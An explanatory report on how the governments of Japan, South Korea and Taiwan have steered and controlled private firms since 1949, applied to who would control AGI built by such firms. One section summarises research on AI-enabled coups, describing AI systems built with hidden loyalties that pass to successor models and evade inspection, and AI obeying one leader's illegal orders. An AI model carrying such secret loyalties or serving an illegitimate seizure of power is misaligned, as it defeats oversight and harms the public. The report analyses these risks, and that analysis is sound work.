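# State–firm partnerships in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and who would control AGI built by them

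## The question: can a democracy work this closely with its firms and stay separate from them?

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are East Asian democracies whose governments finance, part-own and steer some of their leading technology firms. All three matter to the world's supply of artificial intelligence (AI). Asia Times puts Taiwan in the strongest position because it makes the most advanced chips, with South Korea close behind through memory chips and industrial AI. Japan's strength is robotics. Their governments also want AI of their own. Korea Economic Institute's *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* describes a plan to offer all South Koreans free, unlimited use of a chatbot running on Korean models in December 2026. President Lee Jae Myung courts the industry in person. Chanlett-Avery and Lee, of the Asia Society, describe an AI summit in San Francisco where he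 brought together South Korea's top business figures.

Many governments seek close ties with an industry, but those ties matter more if one of these firms builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The same system could draft a tax code, find the flaw in a bank's software and plan a naval blockade. Control of AGI is the power to decide who uses it, for what, and whose orders it follows. If a president can call the developer and get a version for the security service that refuses no orders, the president holds part of that control, even if the state owns no shares in the firm.

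In an autocracy, private ownership of an AGI developer may mean very little, since the ruler can command the owner. A liberal democracy relies on law to keep the state and the firm separate. The government needs a legal power before it can give the firm an order, and the firm can challenge the order in court. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have elections and courts, but their governments also have decades of practice at getting private firms to do what they want. Article 119 of South Korea's constitution, quoted in HBKU's *Country Profile South Korea*, respects "the freedom and creative initiative of individuals and enterprises" and in the same sentence permits the state to regulate and coordinate economic affairs. It is unclear how much separation remains under that much coordination, and the answer may differ from firm to firm.

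### The alliance and its vocabulary

In a developmental state, the bureaucracy steers private firms toward chosen industries with credit, licences, protection and performance conditions. Unlike a plain subsidy, this support comes with a threat to withdraw it. For example, a ministry might lend cheaply to a shipbuilder and stop lending when the yard misses its export target.

The sociologist Peter Evans asked why such steering worked in some countries and bred corruption in others. He compared Korea, where the state promoted industry, with Zaire, where it extracted wealth and gave nothing back, and placed Brazil and India somewhere between. His answer was embedded autonomy, which means that officials are close enough to firms to know them and independent enough to discipline them. Such an official talks to the shipbuilders every week, knows which of them is padding its costs, and can still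 cut off its loans. *The Always Embedded State* (2018) explains that the autonomy came from a professional civil service that could form a coherent plan and avoid corruption, and the embeddedness from ties through which ministries and major industrialists negotiated goals.

Evans was explaining economic growth. His two conditions do not require officials to answer to a court, a legislature or a newspaper, so a dictatorship can meet both. A country can therefore score well on embedded autonomy whether or not anyone restrains its officials.

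In South Korea the state's partner is often a chaebol, a family-controlled business group. Samsung, for instance, makes memory chips, builds ships and sells life insurance. Affiliates within a group trade heavily with each other, so a government that relies on one also relies indirectly on others. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea chaebol internal trading reaches 841 trillion won in 2025, FTC says* (2026) reports that sales between affiliates made up 35 percent of the total sales of the country's 102 largest business groups.

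### Two ways for the separation to fail

"Authoritarian-style risk" is a loose phrase, and it covers three conditions that can come apart:

- The ruler can direct the firm without legal limit.
- The firm cannot refuse.
- No independent body can discover the order or reverse it.

A wartime production order in a democracy may meet only the second condition, because the factory has to comply but a statute sets limits and a court can review the order. A quiet request from a president's office may not meet that condition, since the firm is free to refuse, but the firm may agree because it wants a favour later, without anyone outside hearing of it. If all three conditions applied to an AGI developer, the ruler would control it, whoever owned it. If only one or two applied, the danger would depend on which ones.

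Korea provides some figures on the third condition. Its antitrust regulator, the Fair Trade Commission (FTC), has had to return nearly 290 billion won in fines to companies since 2022 because administrative courts overturned its sanctions, according to *FTC's costly crackdown on conglomerates generates little return* (Lee, 2026). This is rather good news for the separation of state and firm because it shows that Korean companies sue the government and win, though Lee treats it as a record of wasted effort by the regulator. But the refunds are weak evidence about informal requests, the kind of order that ought to worry people most, because these requests, unlike fines, leave no written decision for a firm to appeal or a judge to review.

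A firm can also capture the state, by getting the government to use public power for the firm's ends. For example, a developer's lawyers might draft a licensing rule that then shuts out its rivals. Large firms can do this more easily. Segye Ilbo's *주병기 "대기업 중심 경제력 집중 완화해야"* reports that the chair of the FTC told a meeting of competition authorities in May 2026 that the sales of Korea's large business groups had averaged about 79 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) over five years. That ratio overstates their share of the economy, because sales count the same component each time it changes hands and GDP does not. Even if their true share is much smaller, a government that confronts several of these groups at once risks slower economic growth. Capture and command can also occur in the same transaction, as when a bribe buys a firm a favour and gives the politician a hold over the firm.

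### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Advanced AI makes failure in either direction more dangerous because it could enable a coup in which a small group seizes power illegitimately, using AI in place of many human helpers. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three developments that would remove this check, all of which depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the paper was written.

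The first is AI that openly obeys one leader. In one scenario, a government under military pressure buys robots to replace soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty works like a human spy. A chief executive could have the company's AI researchers build the next generation of systems to serve him in secret. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors, and the army could eventually buy systems that have it. Inspectors may miss the loyalty, particularly if their tools are weaker than the developer's.

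Exclusive access to AI is a danger even if the AI is not disloyal. A few executives or officials could use AI that is much better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion and strategy to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Rising costs make this more likely by reducing the number of developers, and a government decision to merge them into one project would do the same.

A head of state taking the first of these routes would probably need a developer willing to build the obedient system. A chief executive who wants to plant a hidden loyalty needs a state that buys AI systems without checking them carefully. Exclusive access could suit either of them, or both working together. Davidson and colleagues also mention, without vouching for its likelihood, a company that outgrows the state. It keeps a monopoly on advanced AI, grows faster than the rest of the country, and ends up owning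 most of the wealth, and it might never break a law. That would be the most extreme form of capture, so the ruler is not the only person to watch.

### Five tests of separation

The five questions below are a way to describe how separate a firm is from its government more exactly than by calling it "close" or "independent". They were devised for this report, not taken from a statute or established index, and they apply to a shipyard or a chip foundry as well as to an AI company.

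1. Who votes the shares? Votes count here, and shares only so far as they carry votes. Special rights count too: a golden share lets its holder veto listed company decisions, whatever its portion of the votes.
2. Who picks the managers? The formal answer is usually the board, so the useful answer is whoever can get a name onto the board's list or off it.
3. Who can cut off money or inputs? The classic lever is directed credit, loans steered by the state to chosen firms or industries. An AI developer also needs chips, electricity and large customers.
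4. Who can order or punish? Statutes, licences, tax audits and prosecutions belong here, and so does administrative guidance, a ministry's request that has no binding legal force but may carry an implied penalty.
5. Can the firm refuse and survive? Many firms can refuse once. It matters whether they still have their loans and licences a year later.

A government's shareholding alone shows little about its power over a company. Suppose the government owns 4 percent of an invented developer, Seorak AI, and also holds a golden share that lets it veto any new chief executive. Seorak relies on a state bank to renew most of its debt every year, and it trains its models on chips that a ministry owns. Although the state is a minor shareholder, Seorak could hardly refuse a request from the president's office, because refusing would mean losing its credit and its computers.

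Now suppose instead that the government owns 45 of every 100 shares, scattered investors own 35 and the founder owns 20. The founder's shares carry ten votes each and all the others carry one, so the founder has 200 of the 280 votes (71 percent) and the government has 45 (16 percent). Seorak owns its chips, borrows abroad and sells mostly to foreign customers. The government is by far the largest shareholder and will collect the largest dividend, but it cannot choose the chief executive, and the founder can refuse its request for a special version of the model.

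Something close to the first version already exists in Korea, with families in the place of the state. Segye Ilbo's *대기업 총수일가 지분 3.5%로 61.4% 내부 지배* (2026) reports the regulator's finding that the controlling families of large groups directly hold 3.5 percent of the shares on average, but total in-group holdings reach 61.4 percent with the shares held by affiliates, executives and the companies themselves. Affiliates account for 55.5 points of that. The family controls one company, that company owns shares in the next, and the family directs those shares without having paid for them. At SK, the group that includes the memory-chip maker SK Hynix, the family's direct stake is 0.40 percent. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *대기업 총수들, 지분 줄었지만 지배력 오히려 커져···“계열사 자금 활용 우호 지분 확대”* reports that across 31 groups, the average personal stake of the group's head fell from 6.1 to 3.9 percent between 2015 and 2025, while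 total in-group holdings rose from 64.3 to 67.7 percent.

For this reason, Korean competition law already judges control by more than shareholding. The FTC designates whoever effectively controls each large group as its "same person", who then has disclosure duties. In April 2026 it moved the designation at Coupang, a US-listed online retailer, from the company to its founder, Bom Kim. According to the Korea Herald's *How Korea’s ‘same person’ rule is reshaping Coupang oversight*, the regulator's grounds were that Kim's younger brother had chaired hundreds of meetings on logistics and delivery policy. Coupang replied that the brother is not an executive under Korean antitrust law and owns no equity in its domestic affiliates, and said it would sue.

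The same dispute bears on the fifth test. Coupang spent more than $1 million on lobbying in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, and 54 Republican lawmakers wrote to Korea's ambassador complaining about the treatment of American-linked firms. A company with political support in Washington can refuse the Korean government things that a purely domestic company perhaps cannot. Whether that is healthy independence or foreign interference depends on what the government was asking for.

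State-backed AI ventures need the same scrutiny. South Korea is building a national AI computing centre through a special purpose company, one created for a single project with its own shareholders and board. State-backed shareholders hold 29 percent. Kim (2026) points out in *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?* that the government has not published how many directors that stake brings or which decisions need their consent.

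### Is sovereign AI the old policy in a new industry?

Sovereign AI means AI models and computing that a country can train, run and change without a foreign supplier's permission. The idea caught on in Seoul partly because of a territorial dispute. Users who asked ChatGPT which country owns Dokdo, islets that South Korea holds and Japan claims, got the answer that ownership was "disputed". Korea Economic Institute's *The Sovereign AI Debate and Prospects of “Korean” AI* reports similar replies from Meta's and Google's models.

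Buzna (2026), in *From strategic upgrading to sovereign AI*, sees sovereign AI as a return of the developmental state and calls it the "functional equivalent" of the earlier drives into steel, petrochemicals and semiconductors. He attributes both to insecurity. In the 1970s and 1980s, outside threats and scarce resources pushed the three governments to move their economies into higher-value work. A calmer period followed, in which they could put off hard reforms. He argues that rivalry between the United States and China has now brought back both the pressure and state intervention. He points to a $65 billion Japanese package for data centres, supercomputers and chip-making, a Korean support package of $22.6 billion, and $3 billion over three years in Taiwan.

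This is a persuasive account of motives, but a much weaker one of control. A government can want what its predecessor wanted in 1975 and no longer be able to make firms deliver it. Large budgets are poor evidence of whether it still has that power, since a state that cannot command firms has all the more reason to pay them.

Countries without a developmental history are doing the same, which counts against the continuity claim. Lawfare lists the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates alongside Japan and Taiwan among governments that directly support national models, and *Sovereign AI* (2025) adds a state-backed company in Saudi Arabia and a subsidised programme in India. *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* finds that the AI race is driving a new phase of state-building in the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore. Besides Japan and Taiwan, only Singapore has much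 of a claim to the East Asian tradition. A developmental past may shape how Japan, South Korea and Taiwan work with their AI firms, but it cannot be the reason they do so.

Another sign of separation would be firms that adopt the government's language but invest elsewhere. *The Praxis Problem* (Lee, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis based partly on interviews in Seoul, reports this among Korean companies and calls it "strategic decoupling". It also finds that the government sees its role as enabling firms more than directing them. A student thesis is modest evidence, but this one bears directly on whether the government can still steer firms as it once did. *From Developmental State to Platform State* reaches the compatible view that the Korean state now supplies data, computing and standards for private firms to build on, a hybrid that the older models do not describe.

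The state may also have taken the idea from the firms. The Diplomat (2025) traces the Korean campaign for sovereign AI to industry pioneers who began promoting it after ChatGPT appeared, when the internet company Naver and LG were launching their own language models. One of the best-known advocates abroad has been Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that every such programme needs. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues more generally that AI companies helped create the priorities they now offer to serve, and relays a warning that "sovereign" products can hide a dependence on American suppliers. If that is right, part of what looks like a state steering its firms is closer to firms capturing the state.

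The United States and China control over 90 percent of the world's computing power, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). IVA's *Global Outlook* describes a Korean government that welcomes OpenAI and Google while working with domestic industry to become independent of them. On the third test, then, the party best able to cut off a Korean AI developer's inputs may be foreign, rather than the Korean government or the developer itself.

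The answer depends on whether, under strain, a government still withdraws support from firms that fall short and firms still accept terms they dislike. Korea offers one piece of evidence on each side. Its government runs the national model programme in rounds and advances only the teams that pass evaluation, an approach familiar from the planning of the 1970s. But when it first offered private investors a minority share of the computing centre, with the public side holding 51 percent, Kim reports that two tenders failed to produce a viable bidder, and the government rewrote the terms.

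## How the alliances were built, 1949 to 1987

In the decades after the Second World War, many companies in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could not get money, imports and licences without their government, which made its terms hard to refuse. Capital and dollars were scarce, and officials had a large say in who received them. The consequences of refusing varied greatly between the three countries.

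### How a state steers a private firm

The political scientist Chalmers Johnson coined the term "developmental state" in a 1982 book about Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). *Escaping the periphery* (Wade, 2018) quotes his list of the ministry's powers. MITI controlled all foreign exchange and imports of technology. It could give firms cheap finance, tax breaks and protection from foreign competitors, and it could order them to form cartels. Control of foreign exchange gave the ministry power over companies it didn't own. A steelmaker needed foreign currency to buy foreign coal, so MITI could shut down a furnace by withholding that currency.

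South Korea and Taiwan used many of the same tools. The usual sequence went roughly like this:

1. Officials chose an industry, often by looking at what Japan had been making ten or twenty years earlier.
2. They offered cheap loans, tax rebates and foreign exchange to firms that would enter it.
3. They used licences and import barriers to hold off rivals for a while. In 1981, for example, the Korean government gave Kia a monopoly on trucks and gave Hyundai and Daewoo the passenger car market to share, according to Kim (2003), in *Legal Change in Post-Authoritarian South Korea*.
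4. They attached a condition that they could measure, such as an export target or a deadline for matching the price and quality of imports.
5. They kept supporting the firms that met the condition and withdrew support from those that did not.

Exports were a good condition for state support because they are hard to fake. A firm protected by a tariff can sell poor goods at home for years, but foreign buyers have no reason to buy them just to please a Korean ministry. Wade reports that a company's export record affected how officials treated it on every matter, including unrelated requests for help. He describes protection as a buffer that lasted until producers had either nearly caught up with foreign rivals or failed to.

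Many other governments have given firms cheap loans and tariff protection. Wade thinks these three stood out because they set conditions and enforced them, although he concedes that there is no "knock-out evidence" that intervention caused the growth. Whether it did matters less for the question of control, because a ministry that can withhold dollars has power over a steelmaker even if it uses that power unwisely.

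### South Korea under Park

General Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in 1961. Soon afterwards he arrested leading businessmen and, by Wade's account, threatened to jail them for corruption unless they went to the United States and came back with export orders. His government also controlled the commercial banks, so a firm that fell out with it had few other places to borrow.

In the 1970s Park began a drive into heavy industry and chemicals. The government relied on a small group of chaebol leaders to build quickly and on a large scale (OECD 2018). The Kukje group, which grew out of a rice mill and a shoe factory in Busan, shows how fast a chaebol could expand. It entered textiles in 1971, shipping and metals in 1972, paper in 1973, and steel and electronics in 1977. Its assets grew 28-fold in ten years, according to *An Explanation for the End of Political Bank Robbery* (Schopf 2001).

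Kukje financed much of its expansion with debt. By the end of 1984 it owed 1.68 trillion won, and the president of its main bank put its debts at eight times its equity. A group with that much debt has to renew its loans constantly, so expansion made Kukje more dependent on whoever controlled the banks. But expansion also gave it some protection, because the government could not close a group with tens of thousands of workers as readily as it could a workshop. A chaebol's owner might reasonably have expected a rescue.

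Owners also paid for goodwill. Wade, who did fieldwork in Korea in 1979, compares corruption there to a tax. Bidders for public works all knew roughly what share to kick back, so officials gained little by favouring one over another and could choose on merit. His account may describe routine contracts well, but it poorly describes what happened at the top in the 1980s.

### The break-up of Kukje

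In 1984 Kukje, the seventh-largest chaebol, with 38,800 employees, lost 30.7 billion won. It faced too much competition in shoes, its overseas construction work was shrinking, and a new headquarters was using up cash. In December the finance ministry abolished a form of short-term borrowing that Kukje relied on, and on 27 December the group failed to repay $53 million. Its banks, led by Korea First Bank, made emergency loans. Korea First then agreed a rescue plan with Kukje's owner, Yang Jung-mo. Kim says the plan would have reduced the group to six core companies.

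The political scientist James Schopf reconstructed what came next from court findings, press reports and sealed government papers obtained under Korea's first freedom of information law. Early in February 1985, officials from the Blue House (the president's office) and the finance ministry spent a night in a Seoul hotel writing a rival plan. On 7 February the finance minister presented two plans to President Chun Doo-hwan, the former general who had succeeded Park. Plan A would have kept Kukje's main company and sold other affiliates. Chun chose Plan B, which dissolved the group and transferred its companies to other owners.

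On 13 February Chun ordered the president of Korea First Bank to assume Yang's authority over his assets and stock. Meanwhile, the bank told Kukje that it would receive financial support if it restructured quickly. On 21 February the bank's staff learned from a press release that the bank was breaking up its client Kukje. A finance ministry official had written the announcement on the minister's orders and borrowed the signature of the bank's president. Schopf found that only eight people, including the bank's president, had received Chun's order.

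Yang believed Chun punished him for giving too little to foundations that the government favoured, for arriving late at a presidential dinner because of a snowstorm, and for the ruling party's poor election result in Busan, where Yang headed the chamber of commerce. In its obituary of Yang, The Korea Times (2009) also says he fell because he ignored Chun's fundraising drive.

The election is the weakest of these explanations, because Chun approved Plan B five days before the vote on 12 February. The break-up looked like revenge because Busan voted heavily against his party and the ministry apparently held back the announcement until the election was over. The Los Angeles Times' *Kukje Collapse Hurts South Korea Port* quotes a local businessman complaining about the timing.

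There is better evidence about the contributions. Schopf ranked the chaebol by how much they gave Chun relative to their assets, and the top three, Hanil, Kukdong and Dongkook, were the groups that received Kukje's main businesses. Hanil had given 3.8 won for every 100 won of assets, while Kukje, in 39th place, had given 0.07 won. Hanil ranked seventh among the nine largest fibre producers for earnings on assets, so it was not an obvious choice on merit. Kukdong was a fairly strong builder. Chun gave Kukje's steel company to Dongkook, although the finance ministry had proposed returning it to its former owner.

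This does not prove that Chun broke up Kukje because Yang was stingy. The group might have failed anyway, and Korea's Constitutional Court later accepted that one aim was to show the other chaebol that mismanaged groups could collapse. Whatever his motive, Chun could take a company from its owner in two weeks without legal authority. The court's *Case on the Dissolution of Kukje Group* (1993) found that the finance minister had acted on the president's directives with no basis in statute.

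### What a directed loan was worth

The Kukje papers also record the terms of a politically directed loan in unusually exact detail. Hanil took over Kukje's main trading and shoe company, which owed about $450 million more than its assets were worth. The banks wrote off $218.8 million of that and let Hanil repay another $218.8 million without interest, with nothing due for the first 15 years and instalments over the next 15.

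Assume equal annual instalments of about $14.6 million, starting in year 16. A bank that could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere would value the first of these at only $3.2 million on the day of the deal, because $3.2 million invested at 10 percent grows to $14.6 million in 16 years. The last instalment, 30 years away, is worth $0.8 million. Altogether the 15 payments are worth about $27 million:

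Value today = 14.6/1.1^16 + 14.6/1.1^17 + … + 14.6/1.1^30 ≈ 27

On paper Hanil still owed $218.8 million, but by this measure the banks had given up about $192 million of it, on top of the debt they openly wrote off. The $192 million is probably an underestimate, because it is based on a 10 percent interest rate, which Schopf calls concessionary when another buyer received it. The banks lent Hanil a further $70.3 million at the same rate.

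The calculation measures the cost to the banks better than the gain to Hanil, because Kukje might never have repaid this debt and Hanil was taking on a company with large losses. Schopf instead uses share prices to estimate Hanil's total gain at $90.4 million. Hanil paid one won each for 43 million shares that had traded at about 400 won in the year before the break-up and resumed trading at 821 won. Hanil's own shares also rose twice as fast as those of other textile companies.

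Newspapers at first reported a write-off of only $121 million, and the full terms came out in an audited statement in February 1987, two years after the break-up. Outsiders had some effect only at Kukje's steel company. Its workers demonstrated and alleged in paid newspaper notices that Dongkook's managers had switched off machines to count them as scrap and pay less for the company. The government had the assets revalued, and Dongkook's official price rose from 1,700 won a share after its first inspection to 2,785. The former owner sued to stop the transfer and lost.

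Yang had voted the shares and his sons-in-law had helped run the companies, but he could not keep the group going without the banks.

### Taiwan: many small firms and a strong party

Taiwan was a dictatorship too, but its rulers relied less on giant private business groups. The Nationalist party, or Kuomintang (KMT), lost the Chinese civil war in 1949 and retreated with one to two million followers to an island of about six million people. Wade describes a disciplined one-party state that discriminated in favour of the newcomers and needed little support from the local elite.

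American money had a large influence on what the party built. US aid averaged about $600 million a year from 1951 to 1965, in 2016 dollars. American officials opposed new state enterprises and backed those in the government who wanted a mostly private economy under strong state leadership. They only partly succeeded, as the government sold a few state companies but kept the upstream ones, which supply materials to other companies.

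Research was also largely public. Private firms were unwilling to risk entering semiconductors, so in 1973 the government created the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), which employed more than 4,000 specialists in the 1980s. *Building on a swamp* (Cherif, Hasanov and Xie, 2026) describes how ITRI's laboratories negotiated licences for foreign technology, trained engineers, and gave publicly funded research to small firms and to start-ups founded by former government employees. The chipmaker TSMC came out of this system. The planning council above ITRI named priority industries and monitored export results but did not set production targets.

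This made the alliance looser than Korea's. Park needed the chaebol to build his heavy industries, whereas the KMT already owned the companies that supplied basic materials and ran the laboratories. It therefore needed less from any one private firm, and small firms had less reason to seek huge loans. There were also too many firms to direct one by one. The Industrial Development Bureau had about 150 staff in the early 1980s, mostly engineers, who toured factories giving advice and listening to problems. Distrust probably mattered too. Wade observes that rulers of poor countries often fear that newly rich groups will finance their rivals, and the KMT, as a party of outsiders, had more reason than most to worry about that.

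Small exporters could probably decide for themselves how much to export, but they could not organise their industry without the KMT's involvement. Any industry with more than five firms had to form an association. The members elected its officials, but the government or the KMT appointed the secretary, which gave the party someone inside each association.

Many in the KMT elite thought the semiconductor programme was a waste of money, and it went ahead because Chiang Ching-kuo, premier from 1972 and later the country's leader, backed it. ITRI received its funds from the executive and did not have to ask the legislature. Cherif and colleagues count this as a strength because it made it harder for politicians to direct the benefits to their supporters. It also gave people outside the executive one less opportunity to question the spending, although a legislature under one-party rule might not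 have scrutinised it closely.

### Japan: Honda and Sumitomo Metals

Japan had competitive elections and courts that could rule against the government, but the Liberal Democratic Party held the majority in nearly every government from 1955. Wade calls the country "almost a one-party state". MITI's main method was administrative guidance, and two disputes from the 1960s show how far it could go.

In May 1961 MITI announced a plan to prepare carmakers for foreign competition. It would restrict new entrants and sort carmakers into three groups, with two companies making ordinary passenger cars, two or three making luxury and sports models, and two or three making very small cars. Honda made motorcycles and was developing its first cars. Its founder, Soichiro Honda, argued with Shigeru Sahashi, a senior MITI official, and told him that if the ministry wanted his company to merge, it should buy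 shares and propose the merger at the shareholders' meeting. "The government couldn't tell me what to do," he recalled in a 1983 interview reprinted in Honda's *Launching the S360 and T360 / 1962*.

In January 1962 Honda told its engineers to finish prototypes within months, so that it would already count as a carmaker if MITI's plan became law. It put a small truck on sale in August 1963 and a sports car in October. MITI's bill went to the Diet, Japan's parliament, in March 1963 and lapsed in July. The ministry tried again in January 1964 and failed.

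This account comes from a company's flattering history of its founder, and his memory of a shouting match may be embellished after twenty years, but the sequence of events is still informative. MITI needed a statute to keep a determined newcomer out, and the Diet did not pass one. The bill still affected Honda, which rushed into production at motorcycle plants poorly suited to making cars and had high costs as a result.

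The following year MITI used a power it already had to press a steelmaker to cut production. Demand for steel fell in 1965, and the steelmakers' trade association decided that its members should produce less. MITI asked them to organise a cartel, and they agreed on quotas. Sumitomo Metals thought its quota was too low and said it would ignore it. On 19 November Sahashi, by then vice-minister, announced that MITI would limit Sumitomo's imports of coking coal, which the company needed to make steel. MITI's authority over coal imports came from the laws on foreign exchange and trade, which had nothing to do with how much steel a company should make. The case is a clear example of the implied penalty in administrative guidance, where the ministry threatens to withhold something unrelated to its request.

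Sumitomo replied that MITI was violating its right to manage its own affairs and threatened to sue. In the account that the legal scholar Frank Upham made standard, Sumitomo then gave in. By December its president was visiting the heads of the other steel companies to promise his cooperation, having gained only a wider choice of past periods for calculating quotas.

Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats*, say that this is wrong and that Sumitomo won. In their view, scholars mistook MITI's face-saving press releases for facts. Two earlier writers partly agree with them. Kent Calder wrote that Sumitomo went ahead with its expansion, and John Haley wrote that the company forced MITI to retract the threat over coal and raised its own share of production. Even Johnson, who thought that MITI won, noted that Sumitomo got a larger export quota. It seems safest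 to say that the company complied at least in appearance and got something in return. The dispute was also fought in the newspapers and under the threat of a lawsuit, whereas Yang found out about his case when it was over.

Beyond this one case, Miwa and Ramseyer argue that MITI hardly steered Japanese industry, because voters kept electing a capitalist party whose politicians did not give officials the tools to do so. This part of the argument is less convincing, since a pro-business party may be willing to steer the economy if business asks it to. For example, MITI's plans for moving chemical production from coal to oil in the 1960s took up proposals the companies had made first.

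Their evidence on loans is better. The state-owned Japan Development Bank lent heavily to ocean shipping companies, which had to accept government controls in return. Sanko Steamship disliked the controls, so it announced in the mid-1950s that it would take no more state loans, and it raised its money privately. Its market value rose from 3.6 billion yen in 1964 to 514 billion in 1973, and through the mid-1970s no firm in the industry grew faster. Sanko's history shows that a Japanese firm with other lenders could refuse the state and prosper, although one shipping company is not enough to show that MITI was powerless.

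### Did the model need authoritarian rule?

Four scholars did much to shape the theory of the developmental state, and they located its strength in different places.

Johnson credited Japan's growth to an elite ministry that could plan without much interference. As Schopf summarises him, the legislature and the courts mainly served as safety valves for angry interest groups. The economist Alice Amsden, writing about Korea in 1989, emphasised discipline: the state subsidised firms, demanded results in exchange and penalised those that did not deliver. Robert Wade's 1990 book on Taiwan described a government that guided markets without replacing them. His 2018 paper gives much of the credit to Communist neighbours, who frightened the ruling elites into taking growth seriously, and to the United States, which supplied aid and an open market. Peter Evans held that officials needed both close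 ties to firms and independence from them.

Johnson and Amsden agree that the state led, but their differences matter for the question of what stops a ruler from abusing the system. If Johnson is right, a professional ministry should offer some protection, because career officials make the decisions and have a plan to follow. If Amsden is right, a firm that meets its targets should be safe.

The Kukje case is evidence against both. The mid-level finance officials who normally supervised corporate rescues had no part in the decision, and Chun gave a steel company to a group that performed worse than other candidates. Schopf, drawing on the political scientist David Kang, argues that bureaucracies are hierarchies built to serve political superiors, so a capable ministry makes a ruler more effective at whatever he wants to do. But Schopf's evidence comes from Chun's years. He accepts that Park's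 effective bureaucracy contributed to growth, so Amsden may well be right about the 1960s and 1970s, though even a ruler who runs the system honestly for twenty years can leave the same powers to a dishonest successor.

Wade gives another reason to think that authoritarian rule was part of the model in Korea and Taiwan. Both governments repressed labour unions, which held down wages and left more money for investment.

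Japan is the obvious counterexample to the idea that this model needs a dictator, but its strength depends on how closely MITI steered firms. Johnson argues that MITI steered them closely, which would mean a democracy can do so. Miwa and Ramseyer argue that Japan grew without much steering, in which case its growth doesn't show whether a democracy could have done what Park did. The Honda and Sumitomo episodes suggest something in between. MITI could press a company hard if the law already gave it control over something the company needed, such as imported coal. Otherwise it had to ask the Diet, which could fail to act. This kind of steering did not need authoritarian rule, though it was probably easier when the same party was almost certain to be in office the following year.

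Chun could break up a company in secret because the banks obeyed him, the courts gave the owners no protection, and only eight people received the order. Sahashi, by contrast, had to threaten Sumitomo in public, where the company answered him, and their dispute was only over a steel quota.

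## What democracy took away from the state, 1987 to 2014

Mass protests in 1987 forced South Korea's rulers to accept direct presidential elections and a new constitution. Taiwan's ruling party ended martial law the same year, and in 1993 Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) lost power after 38 years. Giving a company a secret order with no legal basis became much riskier for governments. But they lost less of their influence over credit, permits, prosecutions and jobs, and some of that influence worked without an order.

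### Yang Jung-mo goes to court

President Chun broke up Yang's Kukje group in 1985, and Yang filed a constitutional complaint in February 1989. Kim explains that victims of such break-ups could not sue earlier, largely because they had no evidence. Much of the evidence came out in 1988, when the National Assembly held its first public hearings. Investigators looked into Kukje and 57 other companies that Chun's government had treated as distressed.

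In July 1993 the Constitutional Court ruled for Yang, with one judge dissenting on the ground that Yang had filed too late. Article 126 of the constitution bars the state from controlling a private company's management unless a statute allows it for urgent reasons of defence or the economy. The finance minister had no such statute, so the court held that he had violated Yang's freedom of enterprise and, because he acted arbitrarily, his right to equality. The court said the bank should have decided for itself what to do with a failing borrower, and listed lawful options such as starting bankruptcy proceedings, auctioning the collateral or finding a buyer.

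Kim reports that the court distinguished the minister's conduct from ordinary administrative guidance, which it regarded as a recommendation and as more acceptable. That distinction seems right in principle, but it leaves out the hardest cases, in which a ministry controls a company's bank and its recommendation can be difficult to tell from an order.

Yang recovered very little. In May 1994 the Seoul High Court rejected his suit over the shares sold to Hanil, the textile group that had taken Kukje's main business. It reasoned that the government's wrongdoing did not invalidate a contract between private parties. That September, prosecutors declined to charge Chun or the heads of the companies that had bought Kukje's businesses. In the one successful claim, a court ordered Korea First Bank to return 1.3 million shares in a finance company to their previous owner because he had given them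 up under duress. Later ministers could take the 1993 ruling as a warning, but it came eight years after Kukje's companies had passed to other owners.

### Bank credit

Korean governments gradually reduced their control over credit. They began to free interest rates in 1988, and policy loans fell to 18 percent of bank credit by 1995. The largest chaebol also found other lenders, and by 1991 the top 30 got 45 percent of their borrowing from insurers, investment trusts and other nonbank institutions.

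South Korean officials still interfered in finance when it suited them. In 1989 the government wanted to lift the stock market, so it made investment trust companies borrow money to buy shares. The shares lost value, and in 1991 the government spent more than two trillion won to compensate the companies. Kim cites a judgement that financial institutions "largely remained under effective governmental control" in these years.

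This half-reformed system gave borrowers a reason to bribe anyone who could still influence a bank. Korea First Bank lent the Hanbo group's steel company more than 1.8 trillion won between 1993 and 1996. By June 1996 Hanbo's debts were 19 times its equity. Its founder, Chung Tae-soo, had allegedly paid off bankers and politicians across the spectrum to keep the loans coming. Hanbo filed for bankruptcy in January 1997, and courts later sentenced both Chung and one of President Kim Young-sam's sons, who had taken bribes from Chung. The government had used Korea First Bank to break up Kukje in 1985, but a decade later, under an elected president, a firm was capturing the state by buying political help to get money out of the same bank.

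The courts later imposed some discipline on bankers and ministers. They held Korea First's directors liable for taking bribes and making illegal loans, in Korea's first successful shareholder suit on a company's behalf. Ministers who pressured banks, as Chun's had done, now risked trial. The courts found that a former finance minister, Kang Kyung-shik, had abused his office by pressing banks to support another group, Jindo.

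### Permits and requests

Licensing weakened too. The Korean government let its division of the vehicle market lapse in 1987, and Hyundai and Kia entered each other's segments. But Samsung still needed the government's permission to make cars, which it received in 1992.

In Japan the main reform dealt with administrative guidance. Ginsburg, in *Dismantling the “Developmental State”?*, cites an estimate that guidance once made up 80 percent of what the bureaucracy did. Reformers first proposed a law on administrative procedure in 1952, but the Diet did not pass one until November 1993, a few months after the LDP's defeat. By then, Ginsburg writes, the new prime minister, Morihiro Hosokawa, had announced that he would break up the "iron triangle" of the party, big business and the bureaucracy.

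The official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993), shows how the law tries to turn guidance into the mere advice it had always claimed to be:

- Officials must stay within their own ministry's jurisdiction and rely on the company's voluntary cooperation.
- They must not treat a company worse because it refused.
- They must not pressure a company by hinting at a permit power that they cannot use or do not intend to use.
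- They must say what they want, why, and who is responsible. If the company asks, they must normally put this in writing.

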